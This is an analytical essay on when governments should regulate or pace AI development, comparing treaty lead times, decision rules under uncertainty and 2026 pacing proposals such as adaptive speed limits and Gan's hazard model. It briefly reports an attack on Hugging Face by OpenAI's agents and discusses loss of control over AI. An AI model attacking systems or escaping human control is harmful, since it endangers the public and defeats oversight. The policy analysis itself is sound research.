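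The panel also found little evidence on whether existing AI rules work. Unlike the governments in the treaty example, real governments don't know whether a treaty would prevent harm, and they can't learn much about how rules perform by waiting to adopt them.

### The evidence dilemma

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues explain that governments may entrench measures that don't work or do harm if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

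The UN panel puts more emphasis on the harm of waiting, warning that evidence may come too late to use. At the launch in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew a political conclusion, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel itself is not allowed to recommend policies, and it calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Neither the panel nor Bengio and colleagues estimate how many years governments have.

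Evidence can also arrive too late in two ways. First, the technology may have moved on by the time enough data exist, according to a UN News explainer. This has already happened to the biology trial, though researchers can repeat it with newer models. Second, the panel warns that governments may have lost the ability to act by then. This is more serious because better evidence would no longer help them.

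### How long treaties take

The table compares the Council of Europe's AI convention with four earlier treaties. They are a small selection, chosen to show the range.

| Treaty | First mandate | Text adopted | In force | Mandate to adoption | Mandate to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification of nuclear accidents | May 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 4 months | 5 months |
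| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | March 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years 6 months | 3 years 9 months |
| Minamata Convention on mercury | February 2009 | October 2013 | August 2017 | 4 years 8 months | 8 years 6 months |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | September 2019 | May 2024 | Not by late October 2026 | 4 years 8 months | More than 7 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | 12 years 6 months | 17 years 1 month |

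Choosing the starting dates involves some judgement. The Council of Europe asked a committee to study whether an AI treaty was feasible before drafting began in 2022. Governments had also discussed the ozone layer for several years before they gave the mandate to negotiate the Montreal Protocol.

The fastest treaty followed the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, when a Soviet reactor spread radioactive material across Europe. It requires states to tell one another about nuclear accidents that could affect them, and its drafters could build on guidelines the International Atomic Energy Agency published the year before. The slowest treaty bans all chemical weapons and provides for inspections of chemical plants. An AI treaty that only required states to report incidents would be closer to the nuclear accident treaty, while one that capped training and included inspections would be closer to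 the chemical weapons treaty.

An accident alone may not be enough to make governments act quickly. The notification treaty was in force six months after Chernobyl, but the United States and China still had to set up their channel for AI incidents five months after the attack on Hugging Face. Chernobyl had contaminated many countries, which gave their governments a much stronger reason to hurry.

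### When evidence has to arrive

Evidence takes far less time to produce than these treaties. A METR evaluation takes weeks, and even the biology trial took only eight months. If a treaty takes five years, publishing a study a few months sooner makes little difference. The timing of a finding that would change governments' minds matters more, and nobody can predict it.

Governments that refuse to begin a treaty without evidence need it by

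last date on which a rule would still work − lead time

The time needed to prepare a treaty can change whether governments should wait or sign now. In the treaty example, waiting is better only if the chance of learning the truth in time is above two thirds. Suppose governments have an even chance of learning it in any three-year period, and a treaty would work if it were in force within six years. If the treaty takes no time to prepare, they have a 75 per cent chance of learning the truth in time, so they should wait. If it takes two years to prepare, the evidence must arrive within four years. The chance then falls to 60 per cent, so they should sign now.

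The timeline below assumes, purely for illustration, that a new AI rule would stop being useful if it came into force after January 2032.

| Date | AI progress and evidence | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | | Council of Europe begins to study an AI treaty |
| July 2023 | | Last start for a treaty that takes as long as the Minamata Convention |
| May 2024 | | Council of Europe adopts its AI convention |
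| March 2025 | METR introduces the time horizon | |
| June to August 2025 | Biology trial runs | |
| February 2026 | Results of the trial appear | |
| May 2026 | METR's tasks become too short for the strongest models | |
| July and August 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face, then the investigations | First UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| 2027 | UN panel's first comprehensive report is due | Second Global Dialogue |
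| April 2028 | | Last start for a treaty as fast as the Montreal Protocol |
| August 2031 | | Last start for a treaty as fast as the one on nuclear accidents |
| January 2032 | | Assumed deadline |

On these assumptions, governments could wait for the UN panel's comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027, and still have time for a fast treaty, but not for one that takes as long as the Minamata Convention. If the deadline were 2040 instead, they would have until July 2031 to start even the slower treaty. People with the same evidence can therefore disagree about whether there is time to wait for more because they assume different deadlines.

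Governments can also negotiate while the evidence comes in. They adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that industrial gases caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. An international panel of scientists confirmed the link in March 1988, and the protocol entered into force in January 1989. If the panel had found otherwise, states could have declined to ratify. Negotiating early takes diplomats' time and may create pressure to sign whatever they produce, but it lets governments do most of the preparation before they have to commit. Some rules also need monitoring systems that take years to build, and having a treaty text ready does not shorten that work.

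### Early rules can go out of date

Fast progress is a reason to act early, but it also makes early rules obsolete sooner. Between the Council of Europe's first mandate and the adoption of its convention, METR's seven-month trend implies that the time horizon of the best models doubled eight times, or grew about 250-fold. A technical limit written at the start could have been useless by the end. Bengio and colleagues give the current example of rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute. Developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer while it is in use, and a training threshold doesn't count that compute.

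In the treaty example, q is the chance of loss of steering without a treaty and s is the chance with one. If nobody can lift the treaty, signing now is better only if q exceeds s by more than 20 percentage points. Suppose faster progress raises q from 25 to 45 per cent. If s stays at zero, the gap grows from 25 to 45 points and the case for signing becomes much stronger. If the same progress also raises s from zero to 30 per cent, the gap shrinks to 15 points and the governments should wait.

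This is the best reply to the claim that rapid progress always favours early rules, but it is incomplete because a treaty signed later can also go out of date. Waiting avoids that problem only if progress slows down or governments learn to write longer-lasting rules. The reply is also stronger against some rules than others. A compute cap depends on a number that may be wrong within two years, while a duty to report incidents depends on a definition of an incident, which is likely to stay useful for longer. The rules that are quickest to negotiate may therefore also stay useful the longest.

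## Deciding when the probabilities are disputed

Governments may have to decide before conclusive evidence arrives, and experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak openly about the threats he sees. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has dismissed such fears as overblown.

In the treaty example, signing now is better than waiting if p, the probability that AI is dangerous, is above 4/9, or about 0.44. A government that puts p at 0.2 expects to lose 4.4 by signing now instead of waiting, while one that puts it at 0.6 expects to gain 2.8.

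Averaging the estimates can favour either waiting or signing, depending on which advisers are included. If one adviser says 0.2 and another says 0.6, the average is 0.4, which favours waiting. If a third also says 0.6, the average is 0.47, which favours signing. Governments would first have to agree on whose estimates to count, and that may be as hard as agreeing on the danger.

### Choosing without a probability

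Some decision rules need no probabilities. The table restates the treaty example in terms of two losses: the harm AI does while no treaty is in force, and the useful technology that an unnecessary treaty holds back.

| Choice | Loss if AI is dangerous | Loss if AI is not dangerous | Expected loss at p = 0.4 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign now | 0 | 8 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Wait, then decide | 10 | 0 | 4.0 | 10 |
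| Never sign | 20 | 0 | 8.0 | 20 |

A government that minimises its expected loss waits, but one that minimises its worst possible loss signs now, because it then loses at most 8. It also signs now if it minimises its worst regret, which is the gap between its loss and the loss from the best choice in hindsight. The two worst-case rules agree here because the best choice in hindsight always has zero loss.

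The worst-loss and regret rules can also disagree. The original example counted only what the treaty adds, so never signing was worth zero even if AI was dangerous. On that scale, signing now could end at −8 and waiting could end no lower than zero, so a government looking only at the worst result would wait. The worst regret is still 8 for signing now and 10 for waiting, so a government minimizing its worst regret would sign now. The worst-loss rule supports signing now only if governments count the harm they would suffer without a treaty, as they should.

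A serious drawback of both rules is that they favour signing however unlikely the danger is. At a probability of 1 per cent, the expected loss is 7.9 from signing now and 0.1 from waiting. The rules also replace a dispute about probability with one about the size of the losses. If an unnecessary treaty caused a loss of more than 5 a period, instead of 4, both rules would favour waiting.

Treating the outcomes as equally likely is not neutral, because the answer depends on how people list them. If the list is "dangerous" and "not dangerous", the probability of danger is 0.5. The expected loss is then 4 for signing now and 5 for waiting, so the governments should sign. If someone splits "not dangerous" into "harmless and very useful" and "harmless and not very useful", the probability of danger falls to one third, and waiting is better if the losses stay the same.

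A weaker treaty may suit a government that wants to limit its worst loss. Suppose a half-strength treaty has half the effect, and governments can tighten it in the second period but can't loosen it. The loss is 5 if AI is dangerous and 4 if it isn't, so the worst loss is 5. If the probability of danger is 0.4, the expected loss is 4.4, still more than the 4.0 for waiting.

### Quasi-option value with imprecise probabilities

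Governments may know too little to settle on one probability but enough to rule some out. *Quasi-option value and hard uncertainty* (Basili, 1998) extends Arrow and Fisher's idea to such cases. It represents beliefs by a non-additive measure, in which the weights on the possible outcomes need not add up to one.

For example, governments might give a weight of 0.3 to AI being dangerous and 0.5 to its not being dangerous, and leave 0.2 unassigned. In effect, they believe that the probability of danger lies between 0.3 and 0.5. A cautious government judges each choice by adding the missing 0.2 to whichever outcome is worse for that choice. The losses are then

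- 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 for signing now
- 0.5 × 10 = 5.0 for waiting and learning the truth
- 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.0 for waiting, learning nothing and signing late

Learning reduces the loss from waiting by 2.0, the counterpart of the quasi-option value of 2.4 in the base case. Basili calls the gain from being able to learn in such conditions an "uncertainty premium of preservation" and recommends including it when valuing any choice. Imprecision doesn't always make the gain smaller, since the same weights give 2.8 if governments count only what the treaty adds.

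Waiting is still better in this case, and also when the probability could lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6. With a range centred on 0.4, a cautious government should sign now only if the range is wider than 0 to 0.8. Moderate disagreement among experts therefore doesn't by itself justify a worst-case rule, at least with these losses.

### Weitzman and fat tails

The worst loss considered so far is 20. A real catastrophe could be far worse, and nobody knows by how much. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this kind of uncertainty can dominate a cost-benefit analysis.

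The argument depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they become larger. If a disaster ten times as bad is a hundred times less likely, each tenfold step in size adds a tenth as much to the expected loss as the step before, and the total is finite. If it is only five times less likely, each step adds twice as much as the last, and the total has no limit. Economists call a distribution fat-tailed when the probability of extreme outcomes falls this slowly.

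Weitzman gave a reason to expect fat tails. An analyst has to estimate how widely outcomes vary from limited data, and the true spread may be much larger than the data suggest. Allowing for that possibility makes extreme outcomes more probable. More data help, but the tail stays fat even after the analyst updates the estimates correctly. This weakens the case for waiting, which relied on a treaty example where governments know the whole truth by the second period. Real governments might learn what AI usually does and still know little about the worst it could do.

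In the treaty example, let D be the harm that a treaty prevents in each period if AI is dangerous. Signing now is better than waiting when

p > 8 / (8 + D)

The threshold is 44 per cent, as before, if D is 10, 7.4 per cent if D is 100, and 0.8 per cent if D is 1,000. Any probability above zero justifies signing if D is large enough. *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) describes the probability of a climate disaster as low and not objectively knowable, but too large to neglect. Many people would describe the danger from AI in the same way.

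The climate economist William Nordhaus objected that Weitzman's most extreme result, the Dismal Theorem, holds only if people are strongly risk-averse and the tails are fat. People must mind each further loss so much more as they become poorer that there is no limit to how bad ruin can be. A society with those preferences would give up almost everything it had to remove a tiny chance of ruin, and no society behaves like that. If the analyst limits how bad the outcome can be, the expected loss becomes finite.

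Because the possible loss has a limit, the expected loss is not infinite, but an unlikely disaster can still decide the answer. People then disagree about where to set the limit. For AI, some would set it at the deaths of everyone now alive, while others would also count all the people who would never be born.

Pindyck, who separated the two kinds of irreversibility, also considered damage that becomes catastrophic at an unknown threshold. In *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006), he accepts that such tipping points favour earlier and stronger action. He then asks how much earlier and stronger, for example whether countries should cut their greenhouse gas emissions to the level of 1930, and says he knows of no formula for deciding.

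### Sunstein on irreversible and catastrophic harm

The precautionary principle is a common response to dangers that nobody can measure. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when serious or irreversible damage is threatened, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions of the principle forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

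In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed two narrower principles. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. When a catastrophe is possible, they should also take special precautions against the worst case.

The treaty example shows what such an option could be worth. Suppose the delay carries a 30 per cent risk of loss of steering, and some preparation would remove that risk.

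- A government that puts the danger at 0.2 would wait in any case. The preparation raises the value of waiting from 1.4 to 2.0, so it should pay up to 0.6.
- A government that puts it at 0.4 would otherwise sign now, for 3.2. With the preparation, waiting is worth 4.0, so it should pay up to 0.8.
- A government that puts it at 0.6 would rather sign now. If the others refuse, so that it has to wait, it should pay up to 1.8.

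While no joint treaty is on offer, all three should accept a preparation that costs each of them 0.5, even though they disagree about signing. Paying for an option is therefore more promising than trying to agree on a probability, provided that the preparation works. Winter and Bullock make a similar case for AI in *Radical Optionality*, warning that if governments wait until the risks and benefits are unmistakable before they start building the capacity to act, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

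In a later paper, *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backwards. He distinguishes the loss of flexibility, which option value measures, from the loss of something unique. A government that loses the power to regulate AI has lost flexibility. If AI destroyed a language community or a species, people would lose something they might refuse to trade for any amount of cheaper goods. The loss table puts everything on one scale, so it can't represent that refusal.

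### When both sides can claim a catastrophe

Special precautions against the worst case are hard to apply when both choices have a terrible worst case. AI might help cure diseases or stop a pandemic, so a treaty that delayed it could lead to millions of deaths. Closing nuclear power stations to prevent accidents raises the same difficulty if the country burns more coal instead. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* describes regulation itself as a bundle of reduced risks and new harms, much like the technology it regulates.

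Suppose the loss table included a loss of 50 from a mistaken treaty because it held back a medical breakthrough. The worst loss from signing now would then be 50, against 10 for waiting, so both worst-case rules would favour waiting. If someone else argued that dangerous AI would cause a loss of 100 in the first period alone, both rules would again favour signing. If governments choose by the worst case, their decision therefore depends on which side describes the larger disaster.

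Advocates of early limits can reply that extinction is permanent, whereas a delayed cure still arrives. This difference matters if the treaty lasts a few years, though people who die in the meantime don't get the cure. The reply is weaker if the treaty might last indefinitely, because the lost benefits could then be permanent too, and it fails if AI would have prevented some other threat to human survival. Both sides should therefore have to explain how the catastrophe they fear would come about and how much the proposed rule would change its probability.

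People who stress the forgone benefits sometimes appeal to an innovation principle, which holds that regulators should consider how a rule would affect innovation. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the two principles are compatible in their weak forms. On this view, a regulator has to consider both the harm of wrongly blocking a technology and the harm of wrongly allowing it.

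The loss table shows how the strong and weak forms of each principle differ. A strong precautionary principle considers only the losses if AI is dangerous, so it favours signing now. A strong innovation principle considers only the losses if AI is not dangerous, so it rules out signing now. The weak forms use both columns, which is fairer but again requires at least a rough estimate of how likely each case is.

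### Break-even analysis, real options and precaution

Government analysts face these problems when they appraise AI rules. In the Harvard Kennedy School working paper *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is hard to apply to AI rules because the costs and benefits are very uncertain and some of the possible harm is close to existential. They consider break-even analysis, real options and the precautionary principle as ways to deal with these difficulties.

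In a break-even analysis, the analyst works out how large a rule's benefit would have to be to cover its cost, instead of estimating the benefit. For example, the UK government's *UK AI regulation impact assessment*, from March 2023, put the net present value to society of its preferred option at −£351.1 million. Suppose this figure leaves out any reduction in the risk of a disaster costing £100 billion. The rules would then break even if they made that disaster 0.35 percentage points less likely. People who can't agree on the probability of the disaster might still agree on whether the rules would reduce it by that much.

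The method is less useful for the largest disasters. If the disaster would cost £100 trillion, the rules need to reduce its probability by only 0.00035 percentage points. Almost any rule could pass that test, and nobody could check whether it had such a small effect.

Gibson and Tang conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution, but also recommend treating AI regulation as an investment with built-in options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. Regulators would have to monitor how well the rules work and be willing to reopen their decisions. Rinehart uses the same theory to argue for waiting, but Gibson and Tang also value the options that remain after a rule is in force.

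Worst-case rules and real options analysis can still lead to different decisions. If the probability of danger in the treaty example is 0.35, the worst-case rules favour signing now, while the option calculation favours waiting. An analyst who uses all of these methods has to decide which one prevails when they conflict. A general preference for caution doesn't settle the question when signing and waiting both risk serious harm.

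A rule that governments can abandon makes such conflicts less common. If governments have an even chance of lifting a mistaken treaty after the first period, the probability of danger above which signing now is better than waiting falls from 0.44 to 0.375. A government that puts the probability at 0.4 would then have reason to sign alongside one that puts it at 0.6, though one that puts it at 0.2 would still prefer to wait.

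## Limiting the pace of development while evidence comes in

Governments could also limit how fast AI advances and change the limit as they learn more. Such a rule falls between a permanent treaty and no treaty, and in some cases it is better than either.

The payoffs of the treaty example show how. Suppose the probability of danger is 0.2. A period of full AI use is again worth 4 if AI is harmless and −10 if it isn't, or 1.2 on average. In the first period, governments cap use at a share x of full use. They can raise the cap in the second period but can't lower it, because people will have come to depend on the technology. They have an even chance of learning the truth just by waiting, and wider use raises that chance in proportion until full use makes it certain. The expected value over both periods is

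1.2x + 1.2 + (1 − x²)

Here 1.2x comes from the first period and 1.2 from going to full use in the second. The last term is the harm that governments avoid if they learn of a danger in time to keep use at x.

A cap of 60 per cent is worth 2.56, more than full use from the start (2.4) or a complete pause in the first period (2.2). If the probability of danger is 0.4, the best cap is zero, a complete pause.

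### The pacing proposals of 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up, though he does not want training to stop. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

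Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for legislation. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of them is a speed limit meant to prevent AI systems from taking over all the work of building their successors.

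The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, provides the most detailed list of options. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes four for American regulation.

| Option | What companies would have to do | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Use all their computing power to serve customers | They could prepare data for later training |
| Compute floors | Use at least 70% of it for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when models are less dangerous |
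| Older models for research | Use only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research | Auditors must judge what counts as AI research |
| Risk cap | Keep existential risk below a set level, such as 1% a month | Assessors must estimate the risk under pressure from companies |

The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best of these options if governments can run it well, but also the hardest to prepare, so the group would start with a simpler rule. Governments could also adjust the other options as evidence comes in, by measuring what new models can do and raising or lowering the floors. For safety research, the group suggests starting with a floor of about 5 per cent and raising it once the research is clearly producing safety rather than better models.

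A risk cap of 1 per cent a month is lax by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The AI Futures Project, which gives the 1 per cent cap as an example, calls it enormously high but doubts that companies could easily meet even that while AI is improving very fast.

### A speed limit that follows the regulator's evidence

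A developer usually knows more about its systems than the government and doesn't bear all the harm they might cause. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study what a regulator should do in that position. In their model, a company can scale a technology up but never down. The company and the regulator both learn from scaling it up and from the passage of time, and the company learns at least as much as the regulator. The model combines the two kinds of learning that the papers by Gans and by Acemoglu and Lensman treated separately.

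In the example above, a company that bore half the harm would go to full use at once. The regulator could respond with a tax, a fixed cap or a changing cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend the changing cap, which they call an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge, based only on the evidence it has, and sets that pace as the limit. The company pays nothing for staying within the limit and may not exceed it. When new evidence arrives, the regulator recalculates the limit for the next period.

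Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case. They first find the most that any policy could guarantee. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case no policy can do better for society than the path the regulator would choose on its own, which is worth 2.56 in the example.

The speed limit never does worse than the regulator's own path. A company that goes right up to the limit follows that path. A company that goes slower must have a reason, such as private evidence of danger. Suppose its tests indicate a 0.5 probability of danger. A period of full use would then mean an expected loss of 0.5 for the company and 3 for society. The company therefore holds back, which benefits society more than it benefits the company. Since the company counts less of the harm than society does, any reason it has to slow down is at least as good a reason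 for society.

A tax can work better than the speed limit in some cases. Suppose that only one period is left and the regulator knows the company bears exactly half the harm. With a tax of about 1.4 on full use, the company would expand only when society expected to benefit. But if the company bore all the harm, the same tax would stop it from expanding even at a probability of danger of 0.2, and society would lose an expected 1.2. The speed limit suits a regulator that can't rule out being wrong about the company's share of the harm.

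### Why the regulator would keep to it

A policy can offer the best guarantee at the start and still not last, because the regulator may come to prefer another rule. A company that expects this may speed up or hold back to influence the change. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if the regulator never has a better rule for the remaining periods. A rule is better if it does at least as well whatever the company knows and wants, and does better in some cases.

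If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the best guarantee. Any other policy with the same guarantee has to impose the same limit and can't penalise a company for reaching it. Such a policy could still reward the company for going faster below the limit. But the regulator would later want to drop that reward, because without it the company would stop sooner if it found bad news.

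Time-consistency would be useful in an AI rule, since governments find it hard to bind their successors. However, it protects only against a regulator that changes its mind while its aims stay the same, and an election can change those aims.

The model also has one regulator and one company. It contains no rival state that could go faster, and it assumes the regulator can see how far the technology has advanced and enforce the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should lie, who should decide and how to monitor them. A company in a race might expand even if it knew of a danger. It would then always go up to the limit, and society would not benefit from what the company knew.

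A limit on the pace of development also doesn't settle disputes about the probability of danger. A government that puts the probability at 0.2 would set the cap in the example at 60 per cent, while one that puts it at 0.4 would allow nothing in the first period. The two may find it easier to compromise on a cap than on whether to sign a permanent treaty, but the model doesn't address bargaining.

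### Danger from each month and from each step

Slower progress also gives people time to make AI safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a dangerous technology can become safe with time, provided this doesn't happen faster at larger scale. The economist Li Gan focuses on how long it takes to make AI safe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety.

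Gan measures danger as a hazard rate, the chance per month of permanently losing control of AI, given that this hasn't happened yet. Part of it is state hazard, the danger of having a system of a certain capability in operation. This builds up each month, because a misaligned system has more chances to cause a disaster the longer it runs. The rest is step hazard, the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, traces this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In Gan's formula, the monthly hazard is

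(state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both kinds of danger.

Suppose that operating today's systems adds 0.01 of hazard a month and that reaching the next generation adds 0.1 in total. If the step takes ten months, the overall hazard is 0.2. If it takes twenty, the overall hazard is 0.3, because the monthly hazard builds up for twice as long. The slower path is safer only if the extra time lets researchers cut that 0.3 by more than a third.

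Slowing down can therefore increase the risk if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, compute floors would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's main scenario. A rule requiring developers to use older models for AI research would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay it adds comes late in the process, when the systems in operation are most dangerous.

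### Promising both a limit on risk and a limit on delay

Advocates of pacing often promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline for each advance in capability. The deadline is meant to keep a rival from overtaking the country that slows down. Gan asks under what conditions a government can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research will be.

The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. This takes 18 months at full speed. The calculation has four steps.

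1. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final system would be about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research must halve it about 5.8 times to bring it down that far.
2. Even if developers put all their computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes. All the halvings together take at least 17.2 months.
3. The deadline allows 12 months of delay on top of the 18 months at full speed, which makes 30 months.
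4. The minimum productivity is therefore 17.2 / 30, or about 0.57 of the assumed value.

If governments can't rule out a productivity below 0.57, no rule can guarantee that both promises are kept. A higher figure doesn't guarantee success either, because the calculation assumes developers can spend all 30 months on safety research, which would leave no computing power for building the stronger systems.

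Gan therefore adds a policy that does work, in which developers spend a year on safety alone and then repeat the path they would have followed at full speed. Their computing power quadruples during that year, so repeating the path takes one eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to more safety research. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. At exactly 0.69, the probability of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for full speed at the assumed productivity.

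| Lowest productivity that governments can't rule out | Can they promise both? | Cost of Gan's cheapest policy, as a share of five years of AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | None available |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% |

The policy would be more disruptive than the 13 per cent figure suggests. Customers would receive no AI services for the first 30 months, then full service again. At the assumed productivity, the policy that sacrifices the least service cuts customers off for only 7.5 months, but they still lose about half of the first two years' services. Better evidence about safety research is therefore valuable to governments, because it lets them keep the same promises while giving up less service.

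Fixing the monthly risk with a ceiling leaves the dates uncertain. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling would delay development by 12 months at the assumed productivity, but by 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. If governments instead fixed the shares of computing power, as the compute floors do, they would know the dates but not the risk.

A monthly ceiling also guarantees less safety than it seems to. The scenario caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month for all companies together, but if the hazard stayed at that level for 30 months, the total probability of catastrophe would be 77 per cent. The scenario's total is 8 per cent because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time. A limit on the total risk over the period would protect people more directly.

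### One group's judgments

The scenario's precise figures make it look better founded than it is. Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project, including the 18 months, the 75 per cent risk at full speed and the year of permissible delay. The project offered the first two as examples, in a post that its staff had spent less than a week preparing.

Gan also derives the assumed productivity of safety research from a guess by the AI Futures Project, that good regulation could lower the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be to produce it. Nobody has measured that productivity, so a government cannot tell whether the true value is above or below 0.57 times Gan's figure.

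Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median risk estimates are much lower, at 5 to 10 per cent, and shows that the minimum productivity stays the same if the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk. The minimum would change a great deal if governments kept the original ceiling. With a 10 per cent risk at full speed and the same productivity, the final system's hazard would be only about four times that ceiling, and six months of safety research could be enough instead of 17.

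The argument behind the figures is more reliable than the figures themselves. Meeting a strict ceiling requires a certain amount of safety knowledge, but research produces that knowledge at a limited rate, and the deadline limits the time available. Governments that promise both a strict ceiling and a deadline without some evidence about that rate may have to break one of the promises.

### Whether to slow down early or late

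In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause in which developers move their research capacity into safety works best at the very start, when it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. The early systems are not very dangerous to keep running, and what researchers learn protects every later system. A pause that begins after month 16.7 increases the risk, because the systems in operation are already dangerous and little remains for the research to protect.

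This result depends on early knowledge staying useful. If safety research instead becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn at the start loses its value along the way, the best time to begin a pause is month 9.2. Pausing then lowers the risk to 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause. Waiting therefore gains little, and it could fail altogether if governments missed the right moment. At full speed, the scenario's hazard exceeds the ceiling from month 13.1, and a later pause can't undo that breach.

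People also disagree about this in hindsight. In 2023, many public figures signed a letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei considers the letter premature. He compares studying the alignment of the models of that time to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Koh and Sanguanmoo also call the letter premature, because further scaling taught people a lot and did no significant harm. Their paper dates from June 2026, so it could not account for the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents a month later.

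Bostrom argues for a late and short pause. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, that would rise to about 1,400 years. If the only alternative were never to build it, launching it at once would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below

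1 − 40 / 1,400 ≈ 97 per cent

Governments can also wait for safer systems, but people die in the meantime. On these figures, another year of waiting is worthwhile roughly when

yearly fall in the risk from AI > yearly death rate × chance that a launch succeeds

If people have 40 years left on average, 2.5 per cent die each year. If the risk from launching starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about nine years. If it falls by nine tenths each year, the best delay is less than two years. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, waiting saves too few lives to be worthwhile, so it is best to launch at once. Bostrom also finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

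These results are based only on the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom notes that very long delays could be justified if future generations also count and the delays make human extinction less likely. He also warns in an online preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the paper omits other factors that matter in choosing a date. Häggström still calls it a case for accelerationism in *Full speed ahead*, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

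Bostrom's plan also requires governments to recognise the last safe moment to pause and act on it. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by about the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. It worries that a plan to start then might never be carried out, because governments could change their minds or agree too late that AI had reached that point. Its members disagree about whether to slow AI sharply now, but all would start with moderate pacing to gain experience.

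### What happens when the limit is lifted

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could slow down alone for about a year before China caught up, whereas an international agreement could allow a slowdown of years, possibly decades. But a long agreement could leave a large amount of computing power unused. If the agreement then collapsed, companies could use all of it at once and advance faster than they would have without the agreement.

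Such a sprint is not always harmful in Gan's model. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because developers have more computing power afterwards and spend less time with each dangerous system. This holds only if the danger of each step doesn't grow with speed. If rushed developers take more risks, the sprint could cancel the benefit. Governments could reduce that danger by replacing a pause with a speed limit and raising it gradually, so that companies could not use all the spare computing power at once.

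## Why states may be unable to act after waiting

Governments that wait for evidence, or slow AI down while the evidence comes in, expect to act on what they learn. The governments in the treaty example always do, but real governments might learn of the danger and still fail to agree.

### When a later decision counts as a real option

The management scholars Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, compare share options with what companies call options, such as a small investment in a new technology that they may later expand or drop. They argue that a series of decisions is a real option only if the holder can stop, as well as respond to new information along the way. Companies often find it hard to stop.

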